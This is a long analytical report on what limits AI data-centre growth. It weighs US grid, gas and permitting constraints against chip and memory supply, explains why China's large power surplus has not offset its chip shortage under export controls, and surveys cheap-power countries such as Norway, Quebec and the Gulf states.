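Most of the on-site gas generation planned for data centres has not yet been built. In March 2026 data centres worldwide were running 2 GW and planning about 114 GW, of which around 7.5 GW was under construction, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By the middle of the year the American plans alone had reached 189 GW, according to a count by the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor that Human Progress republished. Historically about 30% of proposed American gas projects have reached operation, and at that rate about 57 GW of the 189 GW would do so.

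That could be just enough. BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year. If it does no better, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to reach the 194 GW of data centres that BloombergNEF forecasts. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW of computing equipment in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 GW record. So little on-site generation was running in March that either grid connections have far exceeded that record or much of the new equipment draws less power than its rating.

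On-site power also needs permits and fuel, and both have delayed a large campus that Oracle and STACK Infrastructure plan in New Mexico. The developers first proposed two gas plants, each limited to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the gas turbines and applied to install fuel cells instead. These emit far less but need just as much gas, and the pipeline that would supply it had not been built. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators ordered a full review. Oracle still told investors in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029.

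### Using the grid's spare hours

Utilities build the grid for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, which leaves much of its capacity idle the rest of the time. A data centre that could cut its demand in those hours could connect without new power plants. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres reduced their annual electricity use by 0.25% in this way, the grid would have room for 76 GW of new demand, more than twice the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

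Cutting a data centre's annual electricity use by 0.25% equals switching it off completely for 22 hours a year, or running it at half power for 44. This would waste about $21 million a year in idle capacity at the 1 GW data centre in Epoch AI's cost model, but a delay of even a month would cost far more. The obstacles to such cuts are mostly technical and contractual. Training runs are awkward to interrupt, and cloud companies promise their customers constant service. Ostrovsky says data centres would already offer flexibility if it were easy. A particular site may also lack a power line or substation even if the country has spare capacity.

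Batteries can keep the chips running through peak hours, although they typically run down after a few hours. According to S&P Global (2026), xAI's sites and Abilene have batteries or are installing them, partly because AI training makes demand swing sharply from moment to moment. In March 2026, Michigan regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 GW of storage to help a utility supply another Oracle data centre. Patel roughly estimates that enough batteries and rarely used backup plants could free up about 20% of the American grid's capacity, or 200 GW, but he concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

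### Chips, memory and lithography

Patel argues that chips will limit AI more than power will, because a buyer who cannot get one kind of generator can buy another, while advanced chips have no such substitutes. Making them requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. He thinks ASML could not expand quickly because its suppliers could not keep up, and he expects its machines to be the main limit on AI computing by 2030. Memory chips are also in short supply, and manufacturers cannot quickly convert factories that make logic chips, which do the calculations, to make memory instead.

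Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) supports part of this view. It estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce, if they all ran a leading open model, grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand for tokens appears to grow about tenfold a year, though Epoch AI cautions that its demand figures are very uncertain. The supply estimate already assumes that all of Nvidia's latest chips sold by the end of 2025 are running, so if demand keeps growing faster than supply, compute would be scarce even with unlimited power. For long tasks, such as those of AI agents that write software, the limit is often how fast a chip can read its memory, which extra electricity does not change.

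BloombergNEF reaches the opposite conclusion. Forecasts of chip sales imply that data centres worldwide could add 325 GW between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States, but BloombergNEF expects energy constraints to reduce the American figure by 63 GW. Patel expects far more chips, with factories producing 200 GW of them a year by 2030, yet he thinks power can keep up. The disagreement is mostly about how fast the United States can add power. BloombergNEF bases its projection on the grid's record so far, while Patel assumes that wealthy buyers will find ways around the grid's limits. An American power shortage would not necessarily leave chips idle, because they can also go to data centres in other countries.

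### Opposition, policy and finance

Local opposition can stop a project that has power and chips. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. On 3 November voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. According to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026), the analytics firm Orennia then estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, with the greatest exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

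Opposition has had less effect on the capacity opening in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the projects it stopped were mostly at an early stage, with no equipment on order. By April, at least 12 states had bills to temporarily ban data centres and at least four Indiana counties had enacted such bans, but few serious projects were in the areas affected. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and the state had less than 5 megawatts of data centres planned. That assessment dates from June, before the November votes, which probably matter more. Those votes will mainly affect capacity due in 2028 and later, because a large data centre takes several years to develop.

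Residents oppose data centres partly because they fear higher electricity bills. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that data centres on four American grids paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025, or $3.12 billion out of $8.25 billion. To cover its shortfall, PJM plans a special purchase of capacity, starting in March 2027, and wants to charge the cost directly to the large users who create the need. Its board has also proposed curtailing data centres' use of power (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

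States and utilities are also trying to remove speculative projects from the queues. Texas now asks applicants to prove that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for the grid study and accept mandatory cuts in their supply. An Ohio utility's new terms for large users shrank its queue from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). A shorter queue should let the utility study serious projects sooner, but BloombergNEF finds that most such policies are too new to show whether they help data centres connect faster. Patel says the Trump administration has made air-pollution permits for on-site generators much easier to get, but a federal review is holding up Oracle's pipeline in New Mexico.

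Financing can also slow construction. In March 2026 OpenAI and Oracle abandoned a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2 GW, and Powerstack, Sightline's newsletter, blamed disputes over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of its own needs. Meta quickly showed interest in the space. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026, and to fund about 35% of their investment with it. A company that borrows to buy chips and then waits years for power pays interest on equipment that earns nothing, so slow connections may also make lenders more cautious.

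### Which limit was tightest in each year?

In 2024 chip supply probably limited AI construction nationally more than anything else did, though the evidence is thin. Patel recalls that people who noticed the energy shortage early bought up turbines between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that most buyers had not yet felt it. Power was already the limit at some sites, including xAI's in Memphis.

By late 2025 powered buildings had become the tighter limit for at least some of the largest buyers, including Microsoft. Other companies were choosing to pay extra for speed. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 American data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, whose developers planned to build their own power supply. About 50 GW of that was announced in 2025 alone. Few developers would have chosen this more expensive option if they could have connected to the grid in time.

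In the first half of 2026, chips again became the main limit on AI construction. CNAS reached that conclusion in May, when prices for memory and chip rentals were rising. SemiAnalysis's construction forecasts also suggest this, since buildings were being completed roughly as forecast while compute was becoming scarcer.

Reports from the autumn again described power as the main constraint. In October Jason Tofsky, a Goldman Sachs banker who works on data-centre deals, called it "probably the forever bottleneck". In November a specialist at the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expected 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss their developers' schedules, and Liu also ranked power ahead of chips. These warnings mostly concern projects that have yet to open, so they are better evidence about 2027 and later than about 2026. Chips probably limited how much AI American companies could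 run during 2026 more than power did, while access to power was the bigger limit on how many new sites they could start.

Power could become the tighter limit again in 2027. The research firm IIR Energy expected about 37 GW of American data centres to open that year, but developers had not started clearing land for about 20 GW of that by early August, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). Clearing and construction usually take about 18 months, so another firm, SynMax, expects only a little over 20 GW to open. The article names access to electricity as the biggest obstacle. If chipmakers deliver enough chips for much more than 20 GW, American buyers will again have chips they cannot plug in, unless they send them abroad.

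## Why has China's larger power supply not given it the lead in AI?

China has more electricity than its chips can use, so its total supply does not limit its AI. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, about a third of the world's total and 2.4 times as much as the United States. But only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American export controls stop China from buying or making enough advanced chips, and the ones it does make do much less work per watt.

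### How large is the advantage?

The EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, puts US generation in 2025 at 4,429 TWh, plus about 93 TWh from small solar installations. The gap in new generating capacity is wider. China added 543 GW that year, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, while the United States added 53 GW, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

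| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10,600 TWh | 4,429 TWh |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW |
| Planned additions | 1,500 GW in 2026–2030 | 86 GW in 2026 |
| Share of AI compute sold since 2022 | about 10% | 72% |

Capacity figures exaggerate China's lead. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of its capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced about a third as much as a gigawatt of other capacity. If PJM's discounts applied in China, the 543 GW would count as roughly 170 GW of dependable capacity, and the 311 GW of solar within it would count as 40 GW. The American figures would shrink too, since solar and batteries make up 79% of the capacity planned for 2026.

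The growth in electricity use is a better guide to what China can spare for AI. China's consumption rose by 5% in 2025 to 10,368 TWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase of about 490 TWh was more than three times what all the world's AI data centres used that year. Growth slowed to 3.7% in the first ten months of 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's (国家能源局) *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Internet data services, a category that seems to cover only some data centres, used 40.8% more electricity than a year earlier but only 1% of the total.

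Chinese power stations could also generate more electricity than they do. By the end of October 2026 China had 4,160 GW of capacity, 10.9% more than a year before, and capacity was growing about three times as fast as consumption. In the first ten months of 2026 the average plant ran for 2,406 hours, or a third of the time, down 214 hours from the same months of 2025. These figures come from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). The growing share of solar panels explains part of the drop in hours. But thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, also produced 7.3% less in October than a year before, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家统计局：10月份规上工业发电量7940亿千瓦时 同比下降2.1%* (2026), and many of them could have produced more.

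Chinese commentators also stress price. The economist Andy Xie (2026) argues in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so the country that can run them most cheaply will win, and that electricity determines the cost. Costs at one Chinese site do not support this yet. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Spread over the equipment's life as in Epoch AI's American cost model, that is about $1.5 billion a year. Electricity at the American price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour would add only about $100 million a year, so even free power would cut the site's costs by only about 6%.

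### The gap in compute and in models

Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on whether they include smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves them out, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then (one H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country, and including it would raise China's share to 7% or 8%.

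Smuggling is hard to measure, but there are signs of it in trade records. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI excludes these rented chips from its smuggling estimate. They run on other countries' electricity, so China's own supply does not help power them.

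An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the US share of the computing power in its dataset at 75% and China's at 15%. It covered large AI systems rather than all chips, so the drop from 15% to 10% may partly reflect the change in method. But Epoch AI finds that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen.

The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Asia Society put the American lead at two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gave a lead of "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Anthropic makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers, and wants tighter export controls.

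China is only months behind the United States despite having a seventh of the compute. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese talent, smuggling and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Asia Society doubts that copying explains most of it, since around half of the world's AI researchers come from China and most laboratories distil one another's models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* adds that individual companies, rather than whole countries, build frontier models. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI had only 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute. A single Chinese project that pooled most of the country's chips could have as much compute as a leading American company.

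A shortage of compute may therefore limit how many people can use a country's best model more than it limits how good that model is. But according to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies describe the shortage as one of the main constraints on their models and blame export controls for it. These companies also have less money for chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

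### Why China cannot get enough chips

The United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. The controls also cover the machines that make these chips, including ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Without the ASML machines, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which costs more and spoils more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's for the rest of the decade.

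SMIC could still make far more AI processors than it does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would have advanced capacity for at least 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. China's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million of these stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's main producer, CXMT, has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity. Its output in 2025 was enough for about 250,000 of Huawei's chips, according to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity*.

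Huawei's production plans show how scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half of them use a slower kind of memory, which limits the work they can do well. Another 510,000, including 80,000 of the newest model, the Ascend 950DT, depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's total output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia will produce. Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI chip production.

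China's shortage of AI chips is partly the government's choice. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it. According to Asia Society, remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggest that Nvidia had sold none there by spring 2026. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to use Chinese chips, even if that leaves them with less compute for now.

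### Matching 1 GW of Nvidia equipment

To match an American data centre with 1 GW of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 equipment, China would need about 4 GW of Huawei's Ascend 950DT equipment. Nvidia's equipment uses 0.81 picojoules per operation in 16-bit arithmetic. A cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DT chips draws about 100 kilowatts and performs 31.1 quadrillion operations a second in the same arithmetic, according to Huawei's specifications, which works out to about 3.2 picojoules per operation.

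> speed of the Nvidia equipment = 1 billion watts ÷ 0.81 picojoules ≈ 1.23 × 10²¹ operations a second
>
> Ascend chips needed = 1.23 × 10²¹ ÷ (31.1 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 64) ≈ 2.5 million
>
> power needed = (2.5 million ÷ 64) × 100 kilowatts ≈ 4 GW

Huawei's older CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses Ascend 910C chips, does better on this measure. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that it performs 300 quadrillion operations a second with 384 chips and uses 2.5 times as much energy per operation as the GB200.

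| Equipment | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | about 0.5 million | 1 GW |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 1.6 million | 2.5 GW |
| Huawei Atlas 950 (Ascend 950DT) | 2.5 million | 4 GW |

The newer 950 looks worse than the 910C partly because Huawei gave it less silicon. TSMC made many of the 910C's processors, and Huawei obtained them through another company despite the controls. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and smaller pieces of silicon are less likely to contain a defect. Huawei also designed the 950 for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster. At 8 bits, the 950 does slightly more work per watt than the 910C, but Nvidia's chips speed up as well, so it still needs about four times as much power as the GB200 for the same work.

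These figures can be checked against Horinger, where 170 MW supports the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, mostly or entirely on older Ascend chips. At that rate, matching 1 GW of GB200 equipment would take about 2.6 GW. Epoch AI expects another building there to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, and its projection for that building implies that matching the same GB200 equipment would take about 4.6 GW.

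China would run out of chips long before it ran out of power. Making 2.5 million of Huawei's 950DT chips would take about eight years at the 2026 production rate. All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw a little over 2 GW and use about 17 TWh a year, and China's electricity consumption grew by nearly 30 times that much in 2025. Those chips would match the computing performance of only about 0.7 GW of GB200 equipment, while the United States was on course to add about 20 GW of computing equipment in 2026.

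The comparison favors Huawei in two ways. The full Atlas 950 system has 32 communication cabinets for every 128 compute cabinets, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*, and the 4 GW figure excludes the power they draw. Chinese chips also have less mature software, so they reach less of their rated speed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. By April 2026 DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used the chips for some of the training. But Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage, and the later stages need much less compute than the first.

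Nvidia's chips are also improving quickly. The company claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. If that gain applied to the same kind of arithmetic, matching 1 GW of Rubin equipment would take about 14 million Ascend 950DTs and more than 21 GW. China could generate that much power, but no one could supply that many chips.

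### How China uses its electricity

Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that China's plentiful power shaped the design of Huawei's CloudMatrix system. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell, so Huawei connects five times as many as Nvidia does in a GB200 rack, using optical links that increase power use. The complete system is almost twice as fast as the GB200 rack and draws 4.1 times the power. Huawei's next systems will connect up to 8,192 chips. Connecting many weaker chips suits some tasks, such as running models that divide their work among many specialised parts, but works less well when distant chips have to exchange a lot of data.

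The government also tries to move computing to where power is cheap. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing project, outlined in 2021, sends training, data storage and other work that can tolerate a delay to the western provinces. Services that must respond instantly stay near users in the east. Building and running a data centre in the west, where both land and energy are cheaper, costs 50% to 70% as much as in the east, according to Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026). In May 2026 China opened its first large project to supply data centres directly with renewable power, at Zhongwei in the north-western region of Ningxia. The project has 500 megawatts of solar panels, and the developers plan to add 1.5 gigawatts of wind power.

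Western China has plenty of wind and sunshine, but about 70% of the electricity for the country's data centres still comes from coal, according to IEA figures in Beijing Review. China can also move western electricity to eastern cities. Li (2026) reports in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that 43 ultra-high-voltage lines were in service by July 2026 and that the links between regions could carry more than 380 GW. A Chinese developer can therefore build near the power or bring the power to the users, which is harder for an American developer facing years of grid delays.

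Some of this capacity lacks chips. About 76% of the data-centre racks in the Horinger area are occupied, according to the figure Epoch AI uses. Weak demand could explain some of the empty racks, but racks would also sit empty if chips were harder to get than power and buildings. Construction at Horinger has not been especially fast. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025, and the site reached 170 megawatts in August 2026. It then had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

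The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, central China, is the country's best-known attempt to build a large cluster without foreign chips. It has 100,000 Chinese AI processors, cooled by boiling liquid, in a hall of about 2,000 square metres. Li reports that it had been running for more than a month by late August 2026, and that it could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it were used only for inference. However, xAI was already training models on at least 100,000 H100s in 2025. Li also does not give the speed of the Chinese processors, and without it their number is a poor measure of the cluster's computing power.

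Li argues that the Sugon design works only because China has a unified national grid. I find this hard to believe, because a data centre needs a strong local connection however the national grid is organised, and American data centres can use liquid cooling too. More broadly, Li compares AI to a wooden barrel, which can hold only as much as its shortest stave allows, and she considers electricity the shortest stave in the United States. By the same reasoning, China's shortest stave is chips.

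### When would electricity become decisive?

China's plans for data centres give a rough idea of how many chips it could power. Li reports that official projections have China's computing centres using about 800 TWh in 2030, up from 170 TWh in 2025, an average increase of 126 TWh a year. An Ascend 950DT chip draws about 1.56 kilowatts, including its share of the cabinet's power. With the overheads and rate of use in Epoch AI's American cost model, it would use about 11,100 kilowatt-hours a year.

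> 126 billion kWh ÷ 11,100 kWh per chip ≈ 11 million chips a year

Eleven million chips, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, is more than seven times what Huawei is making in 2026. AI would need more electricity than the government has planned for only if output exceeded that number. At lower output, extra electricity would do little for Chinese AI, because there would be no chips to use it. The threshold would be lower if other kinds of computing took much of the 126 TWh, and higher if the government gave AI priority over other users. If all the growth in Chinese electricity use went to AI, at the 2025 rate, it could power about 44 million new chips a year.

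To catch up with the United States, China would need to match 20 GW of new GB200 equipment a year. That would take about 50 million Ascend 950DTs, which would use around 560 TWh a year, more than the whole growth in China's electricity consumption in 2025. China could therefore face its own power shortage by the time it had enough of these chips. If its chips were as efficient as the GB200, the same computing power would need only about 140 TWh a year, close to what the government already plans to add. More efficient chips would let China do more computing with the same electricity, just as the gas centrifuge let countries enrich more uranium with the same electricity.

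People who expect China's power supply to close the gap think China will first solve its chip problem. Elon Musk expects China to end up with far more compute than other countries, and Yew and Wen report that its larger and faster-growing electricity supply is one of his reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when it may have its own extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines and American power shortages may be worse. AI Futures Project expects the United States to win if AI develops quickly, but thinks China would be in a strong position if the crucial advances came in the 2030s. Asia Society says export controls encourage China to develop alternatives sooner.

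Chinese memory production is growing fast enough that electricity could begin to limit Chinese AI around the end of the decade. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At the 950DT's efficiency, even 12 million would use about 290 TWh a year, more than twice the planned yearly increase.

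Epoch AI nevertheless expects Huawei to remain far behind. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In the optimistic case it would make 12 to 18 million, which is still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further and says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's entire 2026 output. But Huawei is very unlikely to achieve even a 26-fold increase in a year.

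Epoch AI's case is convincing for the next two years, because new factories take time to build and Huawei has already published its plans. It is weaker for the 2030s, because Huawei intends to start stacking layers of circuits in 2030. Stacking could make up for some of SMIC's disadvantage, though Nvidia expects to use it two years earlier. Until then, Huawei plans to improve its chips mainly by putting more silicon in each one, not by making the circuits much finer. These chips will probably draw more power as they get faster, so they may do little to reduce China's electricity needs.

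Importing chips could let China use its electricity for AI much sooner. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. If they drew 1.5 kilowatts each, like the H100s in Memphis, they would need about 4.5 GW. China could supply that much, because at the 2025 rate its electricity use grows by more than 4.5 GW every month.

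## Do countries with cheap electricity become AI powers?

Cheap electricity has not yet made any country a leading AI power. The United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, according to a tally by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database. Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have surplus electricity and are attracting large data centres, but mainly for American companies to use. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, yet it makes nearly all the world's advanced AI chips.

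| | Electricity | AI computing | AI chips or frontier models made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3–4 US cents per kWh at Narvik; about 1 GW spare in the north | 92 MW of equipment projected at Narvik for late 2026 | Neither |
| Quebec | Cheap hydropower, but a higher rate proposed for data centres | Data centres of all kinds draw about 200 MW | Neither |
| UAE | Plentiful; state utilities can put AI first | 5 GW campus planned | Neither |
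| Saudi Arabia | Plentiful | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips announced | Neither |
| Taiwan | 97% of energy imported | Small share of the world total | Nearly all advanced AI chips |
| South Korea | Grid upgrades often late | 260,000 Nvidia chips planned | Most high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | Queue of over five years around Tokyo | 6,128 chips in its new public AI machine | Chipmaking equipment and materials |
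| Ireland | Data centres already use 22% of supply | Large data-centre industry, mostly not built for AI | Neither |
| United Kingdom | Queue of five to seven years | 0.2 GW of data centres added in 2024 | Part of Google's frontier research |

### Hydropower in the Nordic countries and Quebec

Norway's best-known AI project is a data centre that the British company Nscale is building in Narvik, a port above the Arctic Circle. *Inside the AI Boom's Arctic Outpost* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reports that the surrounding region has about a gigawatt of unused power, and that electricity there is so cheap that one nearby hydropower plant had stopped its turbine to save water. Nscale has secured power at 3 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a European average of 10 cents.

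In Epoch AI's American cost model, paying 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8.34 would save about $340 million a year for each gigawatt of equipment, or 4% of the total cost. An analyst at the energy data company Volue Insight expects prices in northern Norway to double within two to three years, partly because of data centres. At 7 cents, the saving would fall to about 1%.

The spare power is also small by the standards of frontier AI. Narvik's first phase will draw around 230 MW, nearly as much as all of Norway's existing data centres combined, and the finished site will draw up to 520 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have more than four times that 520 MW by 2028. Sweden's grid operator expects the Nordic surplus to fall from around 53 TWh in 2026 to 29 TWh by 2030, according to Argus. A gigawatt of AI equipment uses about 7.1 TWh a year, so the 2026 surplus could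 run about 7.5 GW and the 2030 surplus about 4 GW. The United States was on course to add about 20 GW in 2026.

Companies also want this power for data centres that have little to do with frontier AI. Norway's grid operator has reserved 3.4 GW for data centres, over 8% of the country's generating capacity, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Despite plenty of renewable energy, data centers split Norwegian society*. These data centres include sites for TikTok and for Google's cloud storage.

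Quebec has cheap hydropower but limits how much of it data centres can have. Hydro-Québec, the state-owned utility, selects which projects over 5 megawatts may connect. It has also proposed charging new large data centres an average of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, about double what other large customers pay. That is roughly 9 US cents, slightly more than the American price in Epoch AI's model. The proposed rate still needed the regulator's approval at the end of June 2026. The province's data centres draw about 200 megawatts at their peak, according to Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, and the utility expects them to draw about 1,000 megawatts by 2035.

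Iceland generates more electricity per person than any other country and sells most of it to aluminium smelters. Electricity is a much larger share of a smelter's costs than of an AI company's, so smelters have a stronger reason to move to where power is cheap.

### The Gulf states

The UAE has a better claim to being an AI power than Norway or Quebec, but its main advantage is how quickly it can get data centres running. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre over its life in ten countries. The UAE came first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany came last. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can direct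 state-owned utilities to give AI priority, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments.

In the model, a year's delay costs an American data centre $543 million, about 5.5% of its value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. India would overtake the United States, Canada and Finland if it could build as fast as the UAE, even though Canada and Finland have cheap power and cool climates.

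These results depend on a high rental price for chips, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at $10 an hour for each GB200. Their construction times also rely partly on announced dates and leave out early planning and permits. The two-month gap between the UAE and the United States is therefore too small to mean much, but the 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is probably real.

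The ranking also leaves out the 2026 war with Iran. If the war delayed projects by six months and raised construction and insurance costs, the UAE would fall 1.7% behind the United States. A longer war that delayed projects by a year would put it 7.8% behind, in sixth place. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, is more optimistic about the region.

Most of the Gulf's computing capacity is planned but not yet built. The UAE's campus in Abu Dhabi would reach 5 GW, including 1 GW for OpenAI, and Epoch AI expects it to be finished around 2030. The Saudi state-backed company Humain has announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026).

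### Countries without an energy advantage

Ireland became a major host of data centres without a large surplus of power. Data centres used 5% of its electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, and could use 31% by 2034, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The regulator now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand, and to add renewable supply. Ireland has reached the limits of its grid, but only after two decades of growth in which other attractions mattered more than energy.

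The United Kingdom is strong in AI research despite its weak position in power. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, cites a Stanford index of national AI strength that ranks the UK third, behind the United States and China, and Canada, which has cheap hydropower, 14th. Haag warns that such indices depend on how their makers weight each factor. Private investors put about $28 billion into British AI between 2013 and 2024 and $15 billion into Canadian AI, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States. Grid delays do restrict Britain's ability to host data centres. In parts of West London, where data centres have taken up much of the local capacity, some housing developers learned in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 for a connection.

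South Korea has also been slow to improve its grid, and more than half of its recent power upgrades were delayed. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there. Yet two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer that opened in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that the Narvik site will have computing power equal to 265,000 H100s by late 2026, about 43 times as much as ABCI 3.0. Japan also has private clusters, but Epoch AI finds that it now plays only a marginal role in large AI systems, as do Germany and France. All three used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing. Epoch AI says this is because large technology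 companies, most of them American, now build most AI clusters.

### Taiwan

Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. Gas generates 50.6% of its electricity, coal 31.2%, renewables about 15.4% and nuclear power 1%, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. In February 2026 the island had five months of oil in storage but only 11 days of gas.

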